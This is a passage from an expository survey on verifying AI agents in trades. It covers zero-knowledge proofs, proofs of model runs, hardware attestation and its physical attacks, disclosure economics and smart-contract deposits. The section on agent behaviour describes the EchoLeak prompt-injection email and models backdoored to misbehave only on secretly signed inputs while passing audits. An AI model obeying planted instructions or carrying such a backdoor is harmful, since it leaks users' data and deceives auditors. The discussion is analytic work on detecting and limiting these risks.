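- Soundness: if the statement is false and the verifier follows the protocol, no prover can convince it.
- Zero knowledge: when an honest prover proves a true statement, its truth is the only confidential thing that the verifier finds out.

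Most definitions let completeness and soundness fail with a tiny probability. Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, illustrates them with two networks that are the same apart from the numbering of their points. Let the seller be the prover and the buyer the verifier. Both can see networks A and B, but only the seller knows how to renumber A to get B: points 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 2, 4, 1 and 3. (Anyone could work this out for four points, so a real example would have to be much larger.)

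| Network | Links |
|---|---|
| A | 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 |
| B | 2–4, 4–1, 1–3 |
| C, new in each round | 3–4, 4–1, 1–2 |

A round goes like this:

1. The seller renumbers B at random and sends the result, C. In this round, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 1, 3, 2 and 4.
2. The buyer flips a coin and asks how to get C either from A or from B.
3. If the buyer asks about B, the seller sends the renumbering from step 1. If it asks about A, the seller combines this with its secret and answers that 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 3, 4, 1 and 2.
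4. The buyer applies the answer and rejects the proof if the result is not C.

If A and B were different networks, C could match at most one of them. A cheating seller has to send C before it knows the question, so it passes a round with probability at most ½ and *n* rounds with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. For 20 rounds, that is less than one in a million.

The buyer never sees both answers for the same C. If it did, it could combine them to recover the secret. A seller that could answer both questions could recover the secret the same way, so the proof shows both that a renumbering exists and that the seller has it.

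Jaramillo (2021), in *Epistemic Logics for Cryptographic Protocols and Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a much more widely useful protocol. The seller knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ. In each round, the seller swaps the colours around at random and commits to the colour of every point. The buyer then picks a link, and the seller opens the commitments for the two points it joins. If no valid colouring exists, the buyer catches the seller with probability at least 1/*m* per round, where *m* is the number of links. With 1,000 links, 14,000 rounds bring the chance of undetected cheating below one in a million. A program can translate any statement whose evidence is quick to check, such as the one about the million rows, into a colouring problem. Practical systems use more efficient translations.

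### What the verifier learns

Under the definition of knowledge used so far, the buyer learns nothing about A and B. That they match is a mathematical fact, true in every world the buyer considers possible, so the buyer already counts as knowing it. Fischer and Zuck (1987), in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, raise the same problem with factoring. A number determines its prime factors, so an agent that has the number "knows" them even if it has no feasible way to find them. Pucella (2013), in *Knowledge and Security*, traces the problem to the standard logics of knowledge, in which agents know every logical consequence of what they know. Cryptography depends on some of those consequences being too hard to compute.

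Fischer and Zuck defined knowledge relative to a fast program that reads the agent's record and outputs either a correct answer or a question mark. This let them express soundness, but not zero knowledge. In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988) defined interactive proofs using "practical knowledge", but did not find a formula that holds exactly when a proof is zero knowledge. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009) found such a formula in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*.

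Their formula works because the buyer could have produced the whole conversation alone. The buyer picks network A or B at random, renumbers that network to get C, and only then chooses the question by whatever method it uses with the real seller. If the question is about the network it started from, it knows the answer and keeps the round. Otherwise it discards the round and tries again. C looks the same whichever network it came from, so half the attempts succeed, and 20 rounds take about 40 attempts. The fake conversations have exactly the same probabilities as real ones, so the buyer can't compute anything from a real conversation that it couldn't have computed without the seller.

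To state this as a formula, let R be a quickly checkable relation between the initial situation and an answer, such as "this renumbering turns A into B". Write G(t, λ) for "the buyer knows that it can produce an answer satisfying R at time *t* with probability at least λ". The proof hides R if, whenever the statement being proved is true,

$$G(t,\lambda)\;\Rightarrow\;G(0,\lambda-\varepsilon)$$

where ε becomes negligible as the problem grows. In words, whatever the buyer can find out after the conversation, it could have found out beforehand with almost the same probability. The formula takes the truth of the statement for granted, so that is the one thing the buyer can learn about the initial situation.

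The theorem is that a proof is zero knowledge, meaning that no fast program can tell fake conversations from real ones, if and only if it hides every such relation from every fast verifier. Wang outlines the argument. If fake conversations are available, the verifier can generate one at the start and apply the method it would have used after a real one. Conversely, Halpern and colleagues construct, for each verifier, a relation whose answers the verifier can produce after the conversation. If the proof hides this relation, the verifier can also produce the answers beforehand, and so can fake conversations.

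The formula covers a whole system of conversations, and Jaramillo notes that it cannot track what each side knows step by step. It also does not account for the buyer's remaining doubt. In *A logic of interactive proofs* (Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer, 2021), the probability that a run justifies the verifier's belief approaches 1 as the challenges get harder, but every finite run leaves some chance of error. The buyer therefore becomes very confident, and the two agents get common p-belief with p close to 1.

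### Convincing one agent or a whole group

The buyer could have faked the conversation, so a recording of it proves nothing to anyone else. If ten buyers each go through the protocol with the seller in private, all ten are convinced, but none has a record showing that the others are. They have something close to mutual knowledge, but not common knowledge. The ten could solve this by choosing the questions together in public, with each contributing to every coin flip, so that each can trust that the flips are random.

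A non-interactive proof takes less organising. The seller prepares the networks C for all the rounds at once, hashes them, and uses the binary digits of the hash in place of the buyer's coin flips. It then posts the networks and its answers, and anyone can check them at any time. This needs more rounds because a cheating seller can keep trying in private until the hash gives it challenges it can answer. That takes about a million attempts with 20 rounds, or one second at a million hashes a second, and about 2¹²⁸ attempts with 128 rounds.

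A buyer without the secret would face the same task if it tried to fake such a proof, so a copy convinces everyone. Once the proof is deep enough in a ledger, the statement can become common knowledge in the ledger's delayed sense, with the scheme's small chance of error. The participants must also have common knowledge that the scheme is secure and that all of them run the check. Some widely used schemes, including Groth16, also depend on nobody keeping the secret numbers used in their setup, because anyone who keeps them can prove false statements.

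### Proving which model produced an output

Suppose the seller's agent runs on a model that an independent auditor has tested, and the buyer wants to be sure that a message came from that model and not a cheaper one. The seller publishes a commitment *c* to the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. For an input *x* and an output *y*, it then proves that it knows weights *W* and a salt *r* such that

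$$c = H(r \,\|\, W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W, x, s) = y$$

Here F is the public program that runs the model and *s* is a random seed. The weights and the salt stay secret. The auditor has to confirm that *c* belongs to the model it tested. Otherwise, the proof ties the message only to some unknown set of weights.

The seed matters because a language model's output is usually partly random. A seller that picks its own seed can rerun the model until it gets an answer it likes, then prove that the model produced it. The two agents can prevent this by choosing the seed with a coin-flipping protocol. These schemes also work with whole numbers, so the seller has to round the weights, and the proof applies to a slightly different model from the usual one.

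Proofs of model runs have become much faster to produce. In 2021 a system called zkCNN took 88 seconds to prove one run of an image classifier with 15 million weights. In 2024 zkLLM proved a run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof of less than 200 kilobytes. In 2025 zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. A graphics chip can do the 13-billion-weight run in about a second, so proving the run takes hundreds of times as long as doing it. That delay is acceptable for one large contract but not for every message in a negotiation.

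The seller can save money by committing to all its messages and proving only those that the buyer then picks at random. If the buyer picks 1 per cent of them, a seller that used the wrong model for 100 messages escapes detection 37 per cent of the time, and one that used it for 500 escapes less than 1 per cent of the time.

A proof of training shows that the committed weights resulted from running a given training program on data with a given fingerprint, so it has to cover every step of training. Kaizen, a system from 2024, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, so 10,000 steps would take more than three months. The seller could also use the proof to show that a particular file was not in the training data, although the check would miss a slightly altered copy. The proof does not show that the data were accurate or harmless. It takes less computation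 to save snapshots of the weights during training and let an auditor repeat a few randomly chosen stretches, but the auditor then has to see the data, and only the auditor is convinced.

Schemes that rely on challengers need no proof unless there is a dispute. The seller posts its output with a deposit, and anyone may rerun the model and object within a fixed period. If someone objects, the two sides compare their results halfway through the computation and keep halving the part they disagree on until one step is left, which a smart contract can run. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 comparisons. Challengers need the weights, so this method cannot keep the model secret.

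If nobody challenges an output, the buyer still doesn't know whether anybody checked it. Say that one output in ten is false and that challengers check half of all outputs. The chance that an unchallenged output is false is still about 5 per cent, down from 10. Challengers also earn nothing when every output is correct, and if they therefore stop checking, cheating becomes profitable again. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) compare inference proofs, challengers and secure hardware, and find that each involves a compromise on trust, the computation required or readiness for use.

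### How attestation works

Secure hardware is much faster because the chip runs the program normally and vouches for it with a signature. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, survey the main products. Intel SGX isolates selected parts of an application, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics chips on which large models run. The details differ, but a typical attestation has these steps:

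1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When a program is loaded, the chip hashes its code and settings. This hash is called the measurement.
3. The buyer sends a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number, the measurement, the version of the chip's own software and a public key belonging to the program.
4. The buyer checks the signature and the maker's certificate, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
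5. The buyer encrypts its messages with the program's key, so that only the attested program can read them.

The random number prevents the seller from sending an old report. A report meant for a whole group can use the hash of a recent block instead, since nobody could have known that hash before the block existed.

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which program it belongs to and what that program does. To find this out, the buyer or an auditor it trusts has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that its hash matches the measurement. If the program also hashes the model's weights as it loads them and includes that hash in the report, the buyer learns which model is running.

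Anyone can check a posted report, so a group can have common knowledge that it was signed with a key certified by the chip's maker. To conclude that the program is running, the group must also trust that the maker certifies only genuine chips, that the chip's design and software have no exploitable flaw, and that the secret key has never left the chip.

Physical attacks have weakened the last of these assumptions. In autumn 2025, three groups of researchers published attacks called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which use a device placed between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 to $1,000. The attacks worked against products from Intel and AMD, and WireTap and TEE.fail recovered the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an attacker can sign a report for a program that is not running, or that is running without protection. TEE.fail could also make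 workloads appear to be running under Nvidia's protection when they were not. Intel and AMD replied that their chips are not designed to withstand physical attacks.

The attacks require access to the machine, so its owner is the most likely attacker. A report from a server in the seller's office is weak evidence if the seller has much to gain by forging it. A report from a large cloud company's data centre is stronger evidence if the buyer can confirm that the machine is there and trusts the company not to help the seller. Attestation still protects against an operator that controls only the software. Forough and colleagues mention alternatives that compute on encrypted or divided data, but these are 100 to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing.

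### Certified weights in an uncertified agent

Now suppose that everything has worked. A proof or an attestation shows that the seller's messages come from the audited weights, and all the buyers know it. An agent consists of more than its weights, and the seller can exploit whatever the certificate leaves out:

| Left out | What the seller could do | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instruct the model to promise delivery and send junk | Add a hash of the standing instructions to the certificate |
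| Tools | Feed the model a false report that the buyer has not paid | Require evidence of where each tool's reply came from |
| Memory | Restore an older copy, so that the agent has no record of its promise | Post a hash of the memory on a ledger after each trade |
| Second copy | Promise one buyer exclusive rights and sell the data through another agent | Let only the certified program hold the key to the deposit |

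*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these remedies. An identity document lists an agent's model, tools and settings, along with the method of proof for each, and a buyer can check an output against it. For replies from outside services, the paper mostly uses notarised records of the encrypted connection, which show that a reply came from a particular server. A notarised call to a language model typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary one, and Grigor and colleagues used notarised records in a working trading agent.

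The method assumes that the outside services are honest. If the agent's model runs on another company's server, the record shows that the server sent the answer, but not which weights produced it. The operator can also delay, reorder or withhold outputs. Suppose the agent would accept a one-sided deal in 10 per cent of runs. An operator that runs it ten times and publishes only the result it likes best has a 65 per cent chance of getting that deal, and the published output is still genuine. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who interfered with their own agents by impersonating them for financial gain.

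The second copy is the hardest to deal with, because a certificate for one program cannot show that no other program exists. Tying the deposit to the certified program limits what a second agent can do with that deposit, but it does not stop the seller from giving another agent the dataset.

### Behaviour on new inputs

Even a certificate for the whole agent, including its prompt, tools and memory, would not let the buyer predict what the agent will do. In principle the weights, input and seed determine every output, so by the possible-worlds definition of knowledge, anyone with the weights already knows how the model responds to everything. As in Fischer and Zuck's factoring problem, the answers are fixed but nobody can compute them all, since a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 fragments.

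A proof of inference covers one input, whereas "The model never breaks a promise" is a claim about every input. No short piece of evidence for that claim, like a renumbering or a colouring, exists for a prover to hold and a verifier to check. Xia and colleagues note that a bot with fixed rules can be formally verified against its specification, but that current proof systems cannot do this for a model with 13 billion weights. Someone would also have to write the specification, and whether a promise has been kept often depends on events outside the computer.

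The certificate can connect the agent to tests of the same model. If an auditor ran the certified weights through 1,000 simulated trades and saw no broken promises, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. But that figure holds only for trades drawn in the same way as the tests, and the buyer's trade may differ, perhaps because someone designed it to. In 2025 an attack called EchoLeak used a single malicious email to make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data, and the user did not have to open the email or act on it. Attestation would not have revealed this kind of attack, because the program does not change when somebody plants instructions in the text it reads.

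The seller may also have deliberately trained the model to behave differently on some inputs. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that whoever trains a model can make it behave normally except when an input contains a valid digital signature under a secret key. An auditor that can only try inputs would have to forge a signature to find the exception. A seller could have such a model audited, publish the commitment to its weights and prove that those weights produced every output, including the one that breaks the model's promise.

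## Verifiable disclosure of private information

A seller can use zero-knowledge proofs and attested hardware to prove facts about a dataset that the buyer has never seen. But the seller chooses which facts to prove, and the buyer has to decide what to infer from the facts the seller leaves out. Economists worked out much of the theory of this kind of disclosure around 1980, with firms and their customers in mind.

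### Claims and evidence

A seller with bad data can still write "These are the best data on the market", so the buyer learns almost nothing from the claim. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Evidence is more informative because a seller with worse data could not have produced it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts a doctor who claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world" with a trader who says that a box holds ten oranges, which the customer can check by opening it. In Grossman's model, a disclosure can be vague but not false. For example, a seller with a million rows can prove that it has at least half a million, or prove nothing, but it cannot prove that it has two million.

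### How silence reveals the worst

Suppose a dataset has quality 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it for free, and the buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects.

1. If no seller proves anything, the buyer pays the average, 2. A seller with quality 3 can get 3 by proving it, so it does.
2. A silent seller must now have quality 1 or 2, so the buyer pays 1.5 for silence. A seller with quality 2 therefore proves its quality too.
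3. Only sellers with quality 1 are still silent, so the buyer pays them 1.

This is the unravelling argument, which Grossman and Milgrom both published in 1981. It also applies to vague statements. Grossman argues that if a seller says a box contains at least six apples, it must contain exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with the statement, so the seller gains nothing by withholding information.

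The argument has four main premises:

- Nobody can produce false evidence.
- Showing and checking evidence costs nothing.
- The seller always gains when the buyer thinks its data are better.
- It is common knowledge that the seller has the evidence.

Costs stop the unravelling early. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a proof costs *c*. A seller at the borderline quality T gets T − *c* from proving its quality and T/2, the average quality of the silent sellers, from staying silent. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, finds T by setting these equal, which gives T = 2*c*. With a cost of 0.1, every seller with quality below 0.2 stays silent.

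The third premise fails for a buyer with a secret maximum price, because if the buyer proves that its maximum is 60, the seller will charge 60. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies parties in this kind of position and finds that, in some equilibria, being able to show evidence leaves them worse off than having none to show.

Each round of the argument uses more levels of common knowledge. In step 2, the seller with quality 2 discloses because it expects the buyer to be suspicious of silence, so it has to know that the buyer knows it has evidence. In step 3, the buyer has to know that the seller knows this. Each further round adds two more levels. If quality can be anything between 0 and 1, the price a silent seller gets halves each round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, without ever reaching 0, so complete unravelling needs every level.

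### When the seller may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that managers keep quiet about forecasts that would not help a competitor because investors can't be sure the managers have forecasts. Suppose quality is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller has evidence of it with probability ½, whatever the quality. A seller without evidence cannot prove that it has none.

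If sellers with evidence stay silent below some quality T, the buyer can meet two kinds of silence. With probability ½ the seller has no evidence, and its average quality is ½. With probability T/2 the seller is hiding evidence, and its average quality is T/2. The buyer therefore pays this much for silence:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac{T}{2}\cdot\tfrac{T}{2}}{\tfrac12+\tfrac{T}{2}}=\frac{1+T^2}{2(1+T)}$$

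A seller with quality exactly T must be indifferent between getting this price and proving its quality, so the price equals T. This gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T = √2 − 1, about 0.41.

About 29 per cent of silent sellers are hiding something. They gain at the expense of sellers that have no evidence, which get 0.41 for data worth 0.5 on average. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) points out that silence becomes more suspicious as the seller becomes more likely to have evidence. But a seller that has evidence 90 per cent of the time still stays silent when its data is worth less than 0.24, and one that has evidence 99 per cent of the time stays silent when its data is worth less than 0.09.

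Auditors could post a notice on a public ledger whenever they delivered a report. It would then be common knowledge which sellers had a report, and unravelling would resume. A private note to the buyer would help less because it would not create common knowledge.

People follow this logic only roughly. In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego ran experiments with both checkable and uncheckable messages. Subjects' behavior changed in the direction of the theory's main predictions, but not always by the predicted amount. Smith notes that managers publish bad news more often than these models can explain, perhaps to gain a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. An agent that treats every silence as an admission could therefore misjudge the other side.

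### Disclosure in return for a matching commitment

Evidence can also reveal more than its owner wants to show. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. It also has a weak point in one of two places, and any inspector who assesses the army will learn where it is.

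In an illustrative case, the territory is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. Country 2 therefore expects 0.6 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 0.6, country 2 accepts either way and country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, which gives country 1 an expected 0.74, so it offers 0.2. A strong country 2 could let the inspectors in, but country 1 would then offer 0.6, no more than country 2 expects from war, and would also attack the weak point. A strong country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the two countries fight.

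DiGiovanni and Clifton add a device that each side submits before play. Each device reads the other, then determines what its owner will do and whether to disclose its owner's private information. Country 2's device could be set to admit inspectors only if country 1's device rules out attacking the weak point and offers 0.7 to a strong opponent and 0.2 to a weak one. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, a weak one still gets 0.2, and country 1's expected payoff is 0.75 instead of 0.74.

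Under their theorem, the equilibrium payoffs of such games are exactly those that meet two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan produces them. Each agent, knowing its own private information, must also expect at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff without revealing their information to it. Every efficient outcome that meets the second condition is therefore possible. In an earlier theorem by Forges, which did not include verifiable disclosure, the only possible outcomes were those in which no agent gains by lying about its private information. In some bargaining problems, no efficient outcome meets that requirement.

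The theorem's assumptions are strong. Disclosure must be verifiable, the devices must be binding and able to respond to each other, and the agents need the same prior probabilities and a trustworthy source of shared random numbers. The theorem also allows many equilibria, so agents that aim for different outcomes may punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton say neither human institutions nor AI systems at the time had the necessary transparency. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such schemes make agents reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

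### Proving a single attribute

The inspection reveals the weak point only because it must disclose everything or nothing. Cryptography lets an agent disclose one attribute and keep the rest private. For example, an auditor can record a dataset's row count, error rate and sources, commit to each value with its own salted hash, and sign the list of hashes. The seller can then reveal the salt and value for the row count alone. With a zero-knowledge proof, the seller could even show that the row count is above a million without revealing the exact number. If neutral inspectors signed separate statements of the army's strength and its weak point, country 2 could prove its strength without exposing itself to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss when partial disclosure is enough for an efficient outcome, and give examples where it isn't.

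The buyer can still draw conclusions about an attribute that the seller hides. The signed list shows how many attributes the auditor recorded, so the seller can't pretend that it has no evidence on error rates. If the seller has no other reason to hide the rate, the buyer will assume it is bad. Similarly, if the seller chooses the threshold in "more than a million rows", the buyer will conclude that there are barely more than a million. The proof hides the exact number only if the buyer or an industry standard sets the threshold.

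### Hidden rules with proven properties

An agent may also want to commit to the rules of a sale while keeping them private. Economists call such rules a mechanism, and the usual way to commit to one is to publish it, but this can reveal private information. For example, if buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a seller with cost *k* makes the most profit on average by charging (100 + *k*)/2, so a posted price of 70 reveals a cost of 40.

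Goethe tried to avoid this by leaving a secret minimum price for one of his works with his lawyer, who was to compare it with the publisher's offer. The lawyer leaked the figure, and the publisher could offer exactly that. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, replace the lawyer with cryptography:

1. The seller publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rules, with a zero-knowledge proof that they have the promised properties. Typical ones are that nobody loses by taking part and nobody gains by misreporting what the item is worth to them.
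2. The buyer reports its value.
3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that the committed rules produce it.

In the simplest example, the rule is a single hidden price. If the buyer's value is at least the price, the seller reveals the price and the sale goes ahead. Otherwise, the seller proves only that the price is higher than the value. To make this proof possible, the seller commits to each binary digit of the price separately, sending g^ρ for a 0 and h^ρ for a 1. Here g and h are public numbers, ρ is a fresh random exponent and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. To open the same commitment as both 0 and 1, the seller would have to find the exponent x for which g^x = h. This exponent is called a discrete logarithm, and finding it is thought to be infeasible for large enough primes.

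Suppose the price is 6 and the buyer reports 4. The seller has to prove that the price is at least 5. In binary, 5 is 101 and 6 is 110. Wherever 5 has a 1, the price must have a 1 in the same position or in an earlier position where 5 has a 0. The price meets this condition at the first position because its first digit is 1, and at the third because its second digit is 1 where 5 has a 0. For each of these two positions, the seller proves that at least one suitable digit is a 1 without revealing which, so the buyer learns only that the price is at least 5.

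Other rules need a proof that buyers do best by reporting their true value. In one example, the seller sets one price for a half chance of getting the item and a second price for the other half. A buyer gets the first half chance if half its reported value is at least the first price, and also gets the other half if that amount is at least the second price. With prices of 40 and 20, a buyer who values the item at 70 gets nothing by reporting 70, but gets the item for 60 by reporting 80. Canetti and colleagues prove that reporting the true value is always best exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove this inequality while keeping both prices secret.

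The method provably works for any mechanism, with a tiny chance of error, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard and nobody has enormous computing power. The simple examples would run on a smartwatch. They could also use elliptic curves, but then the recent doubts about those curves would apply to them too. If a seller breaks its own rules, the check fails and the buyer knows, but the protocol doesn't make the seller hand over the item.

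### Showing an idea and taking it back

Proofs work well for facts that an agent can state precisely. But a buyer may want to look through a dataset to judge whether it is useful, and after seeing the data, the buyer has no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for information in general, and inventors face it whenever they pitch an idea. They can ask for a non-disclosure agreement, but these are costly to monitor and enforce.

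Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, propose that the buyer should be able to forget. They model this as a pill that erases chosen memories, taken in full view of the other players. A person can't do this, but a program in attested hardware can. In the data trade, it might work as follows:

1. Both agents check the attestation of a small program that holds the buyer's payment.
2. The seller loads the dataset, and the buyer loads a copy of its agent.
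3. The copy inspects the data and outputs only "buy" or "don't buy".
4. If the copy buys, the program releases the data and the payment. If not, it returns the payment and deletes the copy with everything it saw.

The same method could settle the dispute between the two countries, since an inspector that forgets the weak point cannot help anyone attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest something similar, a secure box where copies of the agents read each other's code. The box erases its contents if a copy tries to pass on anything it shouldn't. Schlegel and Sun note that the unravelling results assume nobody can take a disclosure back, so forgetting may change what agents choose to show.

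Forgetting can even benefit the agent that forgets. Schlegel and Sun describe a pharmacist who sells to the same customer on two days. The customer's value for the product is the same on both days and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the pharmacist remembers the first day, she charges 0.3 that day, then 0.6 on the second day if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. The customer foresees this and buys on the first day only if his value is at least 0.6. Over the two days she earns 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. If she is sure to forget him, he buys whenever his value is at least the price, so she charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average.

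All this depends on the deletion actually happening. The buyer must not own the machine if owning it would let them forge an attestation or read the memory. Schlegel and Sun also mention attacks that infer secrets from a program's timing or memory use. The agent's answer can also leak information. For example, a buyer could write an agent that refuses to buy whenever a certain person appears in the data. Since each answer carries one bit, 20 inspections can pick out one entry among a million. The seller should therefore limit inspections or charge for them.

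### What true evidence can leave out

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which chart to show. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), a sender privately decides which tests to run as well as which results to show. A seller could keep testing a bad dataset until it passes by luck, then attach a valid proof to the pass. An operator could do the same by rerunning an agent until it likes the output. Unravelling doesn't expose the failed tests, because the buyer doesn't know how many tests there were. The seller could register each test on a ledger beforehand, but it might already have tried them in private, so it would be safer for the buyer to choose the test.

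A buyer that asks for proofs of a dataset's row count and error rate won't learn that half the rows are duplicates. The buyer can only be suspicious of an omission it has thought of, so it won't be suspicious when the seller doesn't mention duplicates.

A proof that a dataset was complete on Monday stays valid after the seller deletes half of it on Tuesday, so it doesn't show that the dataset is still complete. The date of a disclosure also affects how buyers should read it. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) considers a firm that may receive up to two results over two periods. If the firm discloses only one, investors value it more highly when it discloses that result in the second period. They still suspect that the firm is hiding another result, but they can rule out some mediocre results that it would have disclosed in the first period if it had had them.

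A warranty can cover faults that the buyer didn't ask about or that appear later. Grossman considers a car whose build quality is too costly to verify, but anyone can see whether it breaks down. The maker can promise to pay if it does, and buyers will take anything less than a full warranty as a sign that the maker has something to hide. But a warranty is a promise about the future, so the buyer also needs some assurance that the seller will pay.

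## Smart contracts as enforceable commitments

A smart contract can provide that assurance by holding money in advance. If the seller pays a deposit into the contract before the trade, the buyer does not have to rely on the seller to pay later.

### How large the deposit must be

Suppose that in the data trade each agent lodges a deposit *d*, and the contract destroys it if an oracle reports that its owner cheated. If the oracle is always right, the payoffs become, with the buyer's first:

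| | Seller performs | Seller cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer performs | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − *d* |
| Buyer cheats | 5 − *d*, 0 | 1 − *d*, 1 − *d* |

As with a deposit from the seller alone, *d* must exceed 2 for performing to be the better choice whatever the other agent does. With a deposit of 1.5, an agent that expects the other to perform would still do better by cheating, which yields 3.5.

When both deposits are above 2, each agent can choose without knowing anything about the other. It needs to know about the other's deposit only when deciding whether to lodge its own, and the contract can remove that need by returning any deposit that is alone at the deadline. Because a single program decides whether the deal takes effect, the contract can guarantee that both deposits go in or neither does, provided the ledger does not reverse its records. Messages over an unreliable network cannot guarantee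 this.

Real oracles make mistakes. Let *m* be the probability that the oracle misses cheating and *f* the probability that it wrongly reports an agent that performed. A cheater then loses its deposit with probability 1 − *m* and a performer with probability *f*. Against a performer, performing is better if 3 − *fd* is more than 5 − (1 − *m*)*d*, which gives

$$(1-m-f)\,d > 2$$

With *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.1, the deposit must exceed about 2.9. If *m* and *f* add up to 1 or more, no deposit is large enough, because a cheater is no more likely to lose it than a performer is.

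False reports also limit how large the deposit can be. When both agents perform, each expects 3 − *fd*, and neither will sign unless this is more than the 1 it can get without a contract. A deposit can satisfy both conditions only if *m* + 2*f* is below 1. With *m* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.35, for example, the deposit would have to exceed 8, and an honest agent would lose at least 2.8 on average to false reports.

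*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) derives the same expression for an escrow contract. The contract holds the buyer's payment, and an oracle that errs with probability γ settles any dispute. If each side's deposit in a dispute equals the price *x*, departing from honest behaviour costs an agent at least *x*(1 − 2γ). For a price of 100 and an oracle that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the agent loses at least 80.

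An agent may also gain from cheating in ways the contract cannot detect. If a rival pays the seller *g* to send junk, the deposit has to exceed 2 + *g*, or (2 + *g*)/(1 − *m* − *f*) with an unreliable oracle. The seller can also pledge the same deposit to ten buyers. Cheating all ten brings it an extra 20, and it loses the deposit only once. Two agents can therefore have common knowledge that a deposit of 3 is in place while the buyer does not know whether it is enough. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* warns that penalties after the fact work badly when a rare opportunity to cheat is very profitable, and mentions $20 million in losses from an exploit of this kind.

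### Who informs the contract and who can change it

The error rates *m* and *f* can change once money is at stake. A seller about to lose a deposit of 3 would pay the oracle up to 3 for a favourable report. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* points out that a go-between can take such bribes without risk if no single agent can prove that it lied. A contract could instead follow the majority of three oracles. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. Oracles that run the same language model or copy the same data feed will often be wrong together, so using three of them reduces the error rate much less.

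Where a forfeited deposit goes also affects the buyer. If the contract pays it to the buyer, a buyer that received junk data is compensated, but a buyer that received good data has a reason to claim it was junk. Destroying the deposit removes that incentive to lie but leaves a buyer that did receive junk uncompensated.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) assumes that nobody can change a contract once it is deployed, but many real contracts are upgradable. Typically, a fixed program holds the assets and passes every instruction to a second program, which an administrator can replace. The buyer may read the rules on Monday and trade under different ones at the same address on Tuesday. If the administrator is the seller's principal, the deposit binds the seller only for as long as the principal wants it to.

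Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling (1960) with two conditions for commitment. The commitment must be irreversible, and the other side must reliably learn of it. A smart contract that can be changed after deployment fails the first condition. A mandatory delay can fix this for short trades. If changes take effect only after 48 hours' notice, a trade that lasts an hour runs under the rules both agents read.

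Making the code permanent also prevents anyone from repairing a flaw like the one in The DAO. But upgrades can introduce new flaws. In August 2022, people took about $190 million from Nomad, a service for moving assets between blockchains, after an upgrade accidentally made its contract accept withdrawals without proof.

### What conditional contracts can achieve in theory

If a contract could carry out the agents' moves itself, it could make each agent's move depend on the other's, and no deposit would be necessary. Kalai and colleagues modeled such conditional commitments in 2010. In their model, each player chooses a device that picks the player's action according to which device the other player chose. They proved a "commitment folk theorem", which states that in a two-player game the equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against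 a hostile opponent. In the data trade, each agent can secure 1 by cheating, so an equilibrium can give each of them 3.

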